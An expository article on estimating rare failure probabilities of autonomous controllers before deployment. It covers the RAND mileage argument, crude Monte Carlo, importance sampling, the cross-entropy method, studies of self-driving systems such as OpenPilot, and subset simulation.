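# Rare-event simulation and agent-based hazard testing before deploying autonomous decision systems

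## Why estimate rare hazards in simulation at all?

Rare-event simulation uses computational methods to estimate the probability of events that happen too rarely to count directly. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first of these methods in 1951 for a particle transmission problem, and researchers in many fields have since adapted the idea. Developers of autonomous systems now apply these methods to learned controllers, which are decision systems trained on data or by trial and error. Such a controller may drive a car, keep aircraft apart or carry out tasks on a computer. In agent-based hazard testing, a companion practice, testers place the controller in a simulated world with test agents (simulated drivers, pedestrians, aircraft or programs that perceive and act) and look for situations in which the controller causes harm.

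A developer needs to know before release how often a controller will cause serious damage, but this rate is hard to estimate because a controller good enough to release will rarely cause any. The difficulty is clearest in driving, because human drivers cover trillions of miles a year and governments count the deaths.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk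 is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

These definitions do not require the residual risk to be zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and add that "safe" properly means protected from recognised hazards. A claim that a system is safe therefore does not cover hazards that nobody has recognised, however carefully the developer has measured the others.

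A car driven by a learned controller is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second when a slower car, at 24 metres per second, pulls into the lane 18 metres ahead. The hazard is the difference in speed between two heavy vehicles, the hazardous event would be a collision, and the harm would be a neck injury or a death. Emergency braking, seat belts and a rule that keeps the car off the road in heavy fog all reduce the risk. The risk that remains with these measures in place is the residual risk.

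### The failure probability

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) states the problem in a form that fits any learned controller. A scenario, X, is one complete simulated situation. For the cut-in, it includes the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how sharply the other driver steers, whether that driver then brakes, how wet the road is and the noise in the camera image. The base distribution, P₀, gives the probability of each scenario in ordinary use. A safety measure, f, assigns each simulated run a number, with low values indicating danger.

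Their main example of a safety measure is the minimum time to collision. At each instant one divides the gap by the closing speed, which gives the time until contact if neither car changes speed, and one keeps the smallest value over the run. In the cut-in it starts at 18/6, or 3 seconds. A controller that brakes promptly keeps it near that level. With a controller that brakes late it may drop to 1 second, or to 0, which is a crash. After choosing a threshold g, the tester wants the failure probability

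p = P₀(f(X) ≤ g).

When g is 0, only collisions count as failures. Raising g to 1 second includes near misses, which increases p. The definition doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, so it applies to both a few lines of code and a neural network with millions of parameters.

This p is a probability per scenario, while the public cares about harm per mile or per year. Exposure, the rate at which scenarios occur, links the two. If other drivers cut in once every ten miles, and the controller fails in one cut-in out of a million, cut-ins alone will produce ten failures per 100 million miles. Severity needs separate treatment because p counts a scraped bumper and a death equally. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expresses residual risk as the average of a score given to each scenario, taken over the distribution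 of scenarios. If the score is 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one, the average is the failure rate. If the score increases with the damage, the average accounts for severity too. A formal declaration of residual risk must also state, among other things, the uncertainty in this average.

### Waiting for failures

The obvious way to learn p is to put the controller to work and wait. Suppose that it completes n independent trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

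(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, we can be 95% confident that the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500, but not that it is zero.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. Their benchmark was the 2013 American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles. They treated each mile as a trial and calculated the number of miles needed without a death as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of completing a mile without a fatal failure. At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, or about 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average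 of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that is a minimum. The test is designed so that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles by the same binomial reasoning.

A clean record also gives no more than a ceiling on the rate. To estimate the rate itself one has to see failures. If x failures occur, the statistical uncertainty in the count is about √x, so a 95% interval reaches 1.96/√x on either side as a fraction of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, Kalra and Paddock needed (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% better than human drivers, with an 80%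 chance of detecting the difference if it was real. Their results for deaths, injuries and crashes were:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
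| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the true reduction in deaths were 5% instead of 20%, the last requirement would grow to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years to drive.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes while the miles accumulate. On an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts the conclusion about long waits but points out that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Developers retrain their controllers, and miles from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The benchmark death rate also changes over time; in 1994 the American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

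Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has almost covered the distance. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. However, it accumulated those miles in service, and a developer cannot use them to decide whether to begin service. Waymo treats the figures as retrospective validation and judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to a 2026 news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car. Mileage does not show whether that should count as a failure of the controller.

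Road evidence is already substantial for the more common harms. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark across five metropolitan areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found an 81% lower rate of injury crashes with only about 50 million driverless miles of data, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026). But as the table would suggest, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

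### The cost of crude Monte Carlo

Testing in simulation doesn't endanger the public, and many runs can proceed in parallel. The simplest method is crude Monte Carlo, which draws N scenarios from the base distribution, runs the controller in each, and divides the number of failures by N.

The cost follows from a short calculation. Each run gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the square root of that is the standard error. What matters is the relative error, the standard error divided by p, because an error of one in 100,000 is negligible if p is one in ten and ruinous if p is one in a million. The relative error is

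√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

Setting this equal to a target e and solving for N gives

N ≈ 1/(p e²).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, crude Monte Carlo needs N = 100 million runs. Those runs will contain about 100 failures. This is close to the 96 deaths in the RAND calculation because a 95% margin of 20% corresponds to a standard error of about 10%. Precision depends on the number of failures observed, whether on the road or in simulation, and on average 999,999 of every million crude Monte Carlo runs contain no failure.

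This problem gets worse as the target rate gets lower. O'Kelly and colleagues report a simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a ten-second cut-in takes a third of a second, and 100 million of them take about one processor-year. A company with a large cluster can run that many for one type of scenario and one version of the controller. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To estimate a rate that low with a 10% relative error, a tester would have to simulate 100 billion flight hours, which would take about 380,000 processor-years at the same speed. The tester would have to start again after each substantial change to the software.

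A tester who wants only an upper bound on the failure probability p needs fewer runs. The rule of three holds for simulated runs too, so 3 million runs without a failure put p below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If even one run fails, 3 million runs are no longer enough to support that bound, and a controller whose true p is near 10⁻⁶ will probably fail at least once.

More runs reduce only the statistical error. They don't correct a base distribution that makes other drivers too polite or a simulated road that has too much grip. He and colleagues consider the gap between simulated and real conditions the main weakness of the approach, because it can lead a developer to underestimate the risk. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation among other supplements to road testing, but they also expected uncertainty to persist until release and beyond, so they wanted pilot studies and regulations that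 change as evidence comes in.

### Proof as an alternative

Nobody would need to estimate how often a controller fails if someone could prove that it never does. Such a proof would have to show that every possible scenario is safe, and engineers have done this for systems in simple environments. For a large learned controller in an open environment, He and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is computation, because each added variable, such as another pedestrian or another kind of weather, multiplies the number of cases, and the running time of some methods grows exponentially. The second is conservativeness. To keep the mathematics manageable, a method may replace the controller's exact behaviour with an outer limit on what it could do, and that limit is often so wide that the proof fails even for a controller that would have behaved well. They know of no autonomous vehicle that has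 been shown to be crash-free in real driving.

O'Kelly and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, that nobody can say exactly what the proof should establish. Faster computers would not solve this. Suppose a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, with no further consequences. Whether the car acted correctly depends on how much the manoeuvre endangered others and whether the specification happens to forbid it. The specification also cannot require that the car never be in a collision, because other drivers can hit any car. It would have to exclude collisions that are not the controller's fault, but rules for assigning blame grow in number with the situations they must cover, contradict one another and rest partly on opinion.

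Proofs about individual components avoid some of this, but complex systems often fail where components interact, and manufacturers increasingly buy parts whose internal workings they cannot model. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore test the whole vehicle as a black box.

As a middle course, he and colleagues propose proving that the failure rate lies below a stated threshold, which allows the controller to fail in some scenarios if these are improbable enough. This claim is much weaker than universal safety and more plausible to establish. Their article is a research agenda, though, and does not report such a proof for a working vehicle. The failure rate they want to bound is also the same p as before, so their approach still requires a defensible account of how probable each scenario is.

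### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Testers use simulators to find failures and to estimate their total probability, two jobs that are easy to confuse. To find failures, they look for any scenario in which the safety measure falls to the threshold or below. They may start from any conditions, steer the test agents towards trouble and ignore the base distribution. The search succeeds when it produces a reproducible run that an engineer can use to understand and fix the failure. To estimate the total probability of all failing scenarios, testers need the base distribution.

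Suppose, for example, that a search on the motorway cut-in returns 1,000 failures. In 990 of them, the other car swerves in two metres ahead and brakes as hard as it can. In the remaining ten, it cuts in normally on a wet road at dusk, and the controller misjudges the gap. If the first kind of failure happens once in 10 billion cut-ins and the second once in 2 million, the second accounts for almost all of p but only 1% of the list. You can't tell this from the list alone, because its proportions depend on where the search looked, not on how often each kind of failure happens on roads.

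A search that finds no failures is just as hard to convert into a probability. The rule of three requires independent draws from the base distribution, and a thousand hostile scenarios chosen by hand or by algorithm are not such draws. It is encouraging if the controller survives them all, but the result gives no upper bound on p. An estimate alone is not enough either, because a developer who knows only that p is about one in a million does not know what to repair.

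One set of simulations can sometimes serve both purposes. O'Kelly and colleagues train an altered distribution that often produces dangerous scenarios, then rank those scenarios by their likelihood under the base distribution, so that engineers can start with the failures most likely to occur in traffic. They estimate p from the same altered distribution using importance sampling, which corrects for failures being far too common in the sample.

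## How does importance sampling make failures common without distorting the estimate?

Importance sampling draws scenarios from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the excess by counting each failure as a fraction of one. The fraction is the scenario's frequency in ordinary use divided by its frequency in the altered distribution.

Suppose that one motorway cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap of less than five metres, and that a tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins this tight. Tight cut-ins are then 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each failure among them counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the controller fails in one tight cut-in out of 100 and in no others, the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 crude Monte Carlo simulations would probably contain no failures at all. With the altered distribution, the same number of runs contains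 about 5,000 tight cut-ins and 50 failures. Those failures add up to 50/500, or 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true probability of 1 in 100,000.

### The estimator

The altered distribution is the proposal distribution. Write p₀(x) for a scenario's density under the base distribution and q(x) for its density under the proposal. The importance weight is w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). The tester draws N scenarios from q, runs the controller in each, and calculates

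p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(Xᵢ) 1{f(Xᵢ) ≤ g},

where 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run. To show that this estimate is right on average, start from the definition of p as an integral, then multiply and divide by q:

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ g} p₀(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ g} [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[1{f(X) ≤ g} w(X)].

The last expression is the expected contribution of one run drawn from the proposal. The average contribution of N such runs therefore has expected value p, so the estimator is unbiased.

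Dividing by q is valid only if q(x) is above zero wherever p₀(x) is above zero and the controller fails, which is called the support condition. If the proposal never generates fog, the estimate omits every failure in fog, however many runs the tester does. The proposal can leave out safe scenarios. Even a proposal that meets the condition can generate some kind of failure so rarely that no sample of practical size contains it, and this is the usual reason these estimates come out far too low.

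Unbiasedness concerns the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. The accuracy of one estimate depends on its variance, which is

Var(p̂) = (E_q[1{f(X) ≤ g} w(X)²] − p²)/N.

Dividing by p² gives the squared relative error. Setting the relative error equal to a target e and solving for N gives

N = (E_q[1{f(X) ≤ g} w(X)²]/p² − 1)/e².

If the proposal is the base distribution, every weight is 1, the expectation is p, and the formula reduces to the number of samples crude Monte Carlo needs, about 1/(p e²).

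### The perfect proposal

The variance would be zero if every run contributed the same amount. Since the contributions average p, each would have to equal p. Safe runs contribute nothing, so the proposal must never generate them, and every failure must have weight p. Solving p₀(x)/q(x) = p gives

q⋆(x) = p₀(x)/p if f(x) ≤ g, and 0 otherwise.

This is the base distribution restricted to failures. A single run drawn from it would give the exact answer.

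Testers cannot use q⋆ directly, because the weight of each run is p, the number they are trying to find. Drawing from q⋆ would also require knowing which scenarios fail. It is still a useful target, because a good proposal makes failures common while keeping them in roughly the same proportions to one another as in ordinary use.

### A worked example

Let X be a standard normal variable, such as a standardised score for how aggressively another driver cuts in, and let the controller fail when X exceeds 5. The failure probability p is known exactly in this case and is about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

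As the proposal, take a normal distribution with mean 5 and the same spread. Half of its draws are failures. The weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2)/exp(−(x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x),

so a failure at X = 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and one at X = 6 counts about 150 times less. Because w(x)² q(x) equals w(x) p₀(x), the expectation in the variance formula is

E_q[1{X > 5} w(X)²] = ∫₅^∞ (1/√(2π)) exp(−x²/2 − 5x + 12.5) dx

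= e²⁵ ∫₅^∞ (1/√(2π)) exp(−(x + 5)²/2) dx

= e²⁵ P(Z > 10) ≈ (7.20 × 10¹⁰)(7.62 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 5.49 × 10⁻¹³,

where Z is standard normal. Dividing by p² ≈ 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 6.68, and so N = (6.68 − 1)/0.01, or about 570 draws. That is roughly 600,000 times fewer than crude Monte Carlo needs.

About 285 of the 570 draws are failures, whereas crude Monte Carlo reaches the same precision with about 100. The extra failures are the price of unequal weights. The price can become much higher, as the same calculation shows for other proposal means:

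| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 120 million |

If the proposal has a mean of 10, practically every draw is a failure, but the method is hardly better than crude Monte Carlo. Most of p comes from values just above 5, which this proposal generates as rarely as the base distribution does. Its typical draws, near 10, have such small weights that they add almost nothing to the estimate. The number of failures in a sample is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the estimate.

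### The cross-entropy method

In the example we knew where the failures were. With a real controller, the tester has to find out, and the usual tool is Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method. It starts with a family of distributions q_θ that the tester can easily sample from, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and looks for the member closest to the perfect proposal q⋆. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q⋆(x)/q_θ(x)) over draws from q⋆. Only the q_θ part depends on θ, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

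∫ q⋆(x) log q_θ(x) dx = (1/p) ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ g} p₀(x) log q_θ(x) dx.

The unknown p is now a constant in front of the integral, so it doesn't affect which θ is best. The tester can therefore search for a good proposal without knowing p.

What remains is an average over failures, and the first batch of simulations will probably contain none. The method therefore begins with an easier definition of failure and tightens it in rounds:

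1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal (at the start, usually the base distribution) and run the controller in each.
2. Set an intermediate threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, say the most dangerous 10%, falls at or below it. If that threshold would be stricter than g, use g.
3. Give each run in this dangerous group its importance weight, p₀(x)/q_θ(x).
4. Choose the θ that maximises the weighted sum of log q_θ(x) over the group. For a normal distribution with fixed spread, the new mean is simply the group's weighted average.
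5. Repeat from step 1 with the new proposal until the threshold reaches g.
6. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and estimate p from it.

In the normal example, the most dangerous tenth of the first batch has X above 1.28 and an average of 1.75, which becomes the new mean. Ignoring sampling noise, later rounds move the mean to 3.32, 4.80 and finally 5.19, where about 570 draws are again enough. With 1,000 runs per round, the search takes 4,000 runs, several times more than the estimate but still far fewer than 350 million.

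The weights in step 3 direct the search towards failures that are likely in ordinary use. Without them, each refit would favour scenarios that the current proposal already generates too often, and the mean would keep moving towards extremes. The proof of unbiasedness still holds because step 6 draws a fresh sample, so the proposal does not depend on the runs used for the estimate.

### Three driving studies

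*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied importance sampling to cut-ins. The researchers built their base distribution from 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing, out of 403,581 recorded by instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They described each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision, and used a proposal distribution that altered only the last two. They tested a model of cruise control with emergency braking rather than a learned controller. The braking part approximated the system in a 2011 Volvo.

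They estimated how often a cut-in led to a conflict (the tested car coming too close to the other), a crash or an injury. They stopped simulating when the 80% confidence interval extended no more than 20% on either side of the estimate. For conflicts, this took 364 simulations instead of 5,900. The 364 exclude the cross-entropy search, which ran ten rounds of 100 simulated lane changes.

Their headline gain of 2,000 to 20,000 is much larger because it is a ratio of miles. An ordinary driver meets such a cut-in once every 7.64 miles, so 5,900 cut-ins correspond to about 45,000 miles of driving. The 364 simulations cover only the seconds around each cut-in, a total of 16.4 miles. The ratio of the two distances is 2,770. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of 16, and the rest comes from not simulating the road between cut-ins. The ratio was 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries.

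O'Kelly and colleagues varied about 500 numbers, compared with the few that Zhao and colleagues had varied. Their simulation had six vehicles driving along 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, five of them controlled by neural networks trained to imitate drivers in highway video. The varied numbers included 404 of the networks' weights, so the proposal could change how the other drivers behaved as well as where they started. The search shifted the proposal toward scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it were 20% faster. The researchers kept the proposal close to the base distribution, partly to keep the other drivers realistic and partly because importance weights become numerically unstable with so many variables.

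The reported gain of 2 to 20 times over crude Monte Carlo is the increase in the number of dangerous scenarios the proposal generated. The variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16 for a controller that relied on lidar (laser ranging). For that controller, the estimated chance of a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less was 19.8 ± 8.9 per million with 100,000 runs from the learned proposal, and 20 ± 14 per million with 100,000 crude runs. A crude sample of 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 ± 3.1 per million.

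This comparison leaves out the 500,000 simulations used in the search (100 rounds of 5,000). Using all 600,000 runs for crude Monte Carlo would reduce its standard error to about 4.5 per million, half that of the learned proposal. At this threshold, the search was therefore not worth running for a single estimate. The method did better with a camera-based controller, whose simulations run 15 times slower. The search for that controller used only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million at the strictest threshold reported, compared with 113 ± 46 for crude Monte Carlo.

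Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system, which had by then been used for more than 10 million miles of driving. They connected it to an open-source driving simulator and ran ten-second highway scenarios with five other vehicles and varying weather. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure.

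The researchers found failures by splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, and then trained a normalizing flow on those failures instead of using the cross-entropy method. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable, so it can imitate several separate clusters of failures and still supply importance weights. The resulting estimate had about 100 times less variance than crude Monte Carlo with as many runs as the splitting search and the flow had used together, so the comparison includes the runs used to find the failures.

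OpenPilot failed in about one simulation in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. This rate does not apply to real roads, because the simulation lacked the radar that most equipped cars carry and the system that monitors the driver. Many failures occurred when low sun or heavy rain impaired the camera. Testing the vision and planning software separately would not have revealed one of the failures. In that case, the vision software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made too little allowance for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car.

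### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

The cross-entropy method relies on a graded safety measure. If runs are recorded only as failures or successes, the successes cannot be ranked, so the method cannot select the most dangerous tenth of runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The trained controller let it fall once in about 110,000 runs. Training had taken only 300,000 runs, so even a test of that length would contain only about three failures.

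Earlier versions of the controller had fallen much more often, and the training process had recorded when they fell. The researchers trained a neural network on those records to predict the probability of failure, h(x), from the starting condition x and the stage of training. They then used its predictions for the finished controller to guide their choice of tests.

Even from a fixed starting condition, the controller might fail on one run and not on the next, because some of the randomness was outside the tester's control. In that case no proposal has zero variance. The expectation to minimise is ∫ p₀(x)² h(x)/q(x) dx, and the best choice is

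q(x) ∝ p₀(x) √h(x).

Using √h instead of h assigns more runs to conditions that seldom lead to failure. Failures under those conditions would otherwise be very rare in the sample and have very large weights. If each condition either always or never leads to failure, h is 1 or 0, so √h equals h and the formula again gives the zero-variance proposal.

To sample from this distribution, the tester draws starting conditions from the base distribution, accepts each with probability √h(x), and simulates only those accepted. Rejecting a condition takes little compute because the predictor is much faster than the simulator. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, provided that h never falls to zero where failures are possible. Scaling every prediction by the same factor, such as ten, does not change the proposal. This is useful because old records contain better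 information about which conditions are difficult than about how often the finished controller fails in them.

To estimate the failure probability within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 runs on the humanoid instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. On a simulated driving task, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. The reduction was larger for finding a single failure, with a median of 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving, because a search can stop at the easiest failure to find, whereas an estimate has to include every kind that contributes much to p.

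The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. After 500,000 crude Monte Carlo runs, 36 of the versions had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the learned proposal, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using crude Monte Carlo.

The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. If the predictor underestimates the chance of failure under some conditions, a limited sample will often underestimate p. To guard against this, they suggest also running crude Monte Carlo and using its estimate whenever it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

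### Why the speed-ups are not comparable

The reported gains range from 2 to 20,000, but they measure different things:

| Study | Reported gain | What was compared with crude testing | Includes the cost of finding a proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2,000 to 20,000 | Miles of driving | No |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 2 to 20 | Number of dangerous scenarios generated | No |
| Norden and colleagues | About 100 | Variance for the same number of runs | Yes |
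| Uesato and colleagues | 14 and 34 | Runs needed for a given accuracy | No, but it reuses training records |

The studies also differ in how rare failure is. The number of simulations that crude Monte Carlo needs grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, so the same importance sampling method looks better by comparison on a safer controller. The stopping rule that Zhao and colleagues used implies that about seven cut-ins in 1,000 led to a conflict and about seven in a million to a crash, which helps to explain why their gain was larger for crashes. These four studies do not provide a fair comparison, which would test one controller under one base distribution, require the same relative error of each method and count every simulation, including those spent on the search.

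### Recent work

Recent research has focused on proposals that can describe complicated sets of failures. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities. A long drive has thousands of these, because gusts, sensor errors and other disturbances occur at every step. Their proposal is a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. For a pendulum, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning. The network only has to learn a rule for one step, but the weight of a whole run is still a product over all its steps.

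The method fits the network by minimising the same divergence as the cross-entropy method, and replaces the abrupt boundary between safety and failure with a smooth curve so that near misses also guide the search. The final estimate includes the runs made during the search, each weighted according to the proposal that generated it. On four test systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those of crude Monte Carlo and other importance-sampling methods.

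Importance sampling remains difficult when failures fall into several separate groups. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that cross-entropy estimates become less stable in this case. Mixtures are a natural response because each component can cover a different group. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) restricts the shape of each component so that mixtures remain usable with many variables, and evaluates proposals by the number of groups they cover and the error in p. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, combine several normalizing flows and add a penalty that pushes them apart so that they do not all concentrate on the same failures. Their method needs no failures collected in advance, unlike the flow that Norden and colleagues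 trained.

A defensive mixture limits how much a poor proposal can inflate the variance. It draws a fixed share λ of the runs from the base distribution and the rest from the learned proposal. The density of the mixture is at least λp₀(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the support condition holds for any learned proposal. With λ = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of crude Monte Carlo. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to obtain a high-confidence upper bound on the failure probability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines one with the cross-entropy method to measure rare errors by language models.

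In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of sampling to training robots. They train a risk predictor on the current controller's runs and update it as the controller improves, so it does not depend on old failures resembling new ones. The drawback is that a good controller produces few failures to learn from. They use the predictions to select difficult training examples, then resample by importance weight to bring the mix back towards ordinary conditions. They give every candidate scenario a minimum probability of being selected, but point out that resampling cannot restore a scenario that the proposal distribution never selected.

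## How does splitting reach a rare failure in stages?

Splitting estimates a very small probability by multiplying several larger ones, each of which a tester can estimate from a modest number of runs. In the motorway cut-in, the time to collision starts at 3 seconds. Suppose it falls to 2.5 seconds in one cut-in out of ten, to 2 seconds in one out of ten of those, and so on for each half-second down to zero. A crash then takes six steps and has a probability of one in a million. If the tester can start each batch of runs where the previous step ended, no batch has to produce an event rarer than one in ten.

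### Nested events

Let L₁ > L₂ > … > L_m = g be a falling series of thresholds for the safety measure, and let F_k be the event that f(X) ≤ L_k. Every scenario in F₂ is also in F₁, and so on, which means that P₀(F_k | F_{k−1}) = P₀(F_k)/P₀(F_{k−1}). When one multiplies these ratios together, everything cancels except the last probability:

p = P₀(F₁) × P₀(F₂ | F₁) × … × P₀(F_m | F_{m−1}).

Crude Monte Carlo can estimate the first factor. The second requires scenarios drawn from the base distribution restricted to F₁, and the third requires scenarios restricted to F₂. Drawing scenarios at random and discarding those outside the restricted set would soon take as many simulations as waiting for failures. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for buildings and bridges in earthquakes, instead produces the required scenarios by altering dangerous ones that the tester has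 already found. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to earlier work on splitting.

With 1,000 scenarios per stage, the algorithm that Zuev (2015) describes in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the base distribution, run the controller in each, and sort them by safety measure.
2. Set L₁ so that the most dangerous 100 fall at or below it. These are the survivors, and the estimate of P₀(F₁) is 0.1 by construction.
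3. Grow each survivor into a chain of ten scenarios, all in F₁, which brings the total back to 1,000.
4. Sort the new set, place the next threshold at its most dangerous tenth, and grow chains again.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current set are outright failures. After L thresholds, with n_F failures in the final set, the estimate is 0.1ᴸ × n_F/1,000.

The chains in step 3 come from Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which produce each new sample by randomly changing the last one. The tester proposes a small change to each number in the scenario, such as the gap or the other car's speed, and accepts each change with probability min(1, p₀(new)/p₀(old)), where p₀ is the base density of that number. The controller then runs in the altered scenario. If the safety measure is still at or below the threshold, the altered scenario joins the chain. Otherwise, the chain repeats the old scenario.

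This rule preserves the proportions of the base distribution. Suppose a and b are two values of one number, and the tester is as likely to propose b from a as a from b. Moves from a to b then occur at a rate proportional to p₀(a) × min(1, p₀(b)/p₀(a)), which equals the smaller of p₀(a) and p₀(b). Moves from b to a occur at the same rate, so scenarios that start in the right proportions stay in them. The survivors start in the right proportions because they were ordinary draws that happened to be dangerous.

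Zuev tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer, the probability that two standard normal variables sum to more than 9, which is about 10⁻¹⁰. With nine thresholds and 9,100 samples, he estimated it as 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 58% error is large, but crude Monte Carlo would need about 10 billion samples to expect a single failure.

### Six stages of one in ten

In the cut-in example, splitting needs far fewer runs than crude Monte Carlo for the same accuracy. With n independent samples, the estimate of a stage's probability p_k has a squared relative error of (1 − p_k)/(p_k n), which is 0.009 for p_k = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Over six stages the squared errors add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the product is √0.054, or about 23%. Splitting takes 6,000 runs to reach this accuracy, or 5,500 if the tester reuses the survivors' results. Crude Monte Carlo takes 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054) runs,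 or about 18.5 million.

The tester can also divide the same journey into more or fewer stages:

| Number of stages | Probability of each stage | Total runs for a 23% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.000001 | 18.5 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 74,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 16,500 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 5,800 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 7,400 |

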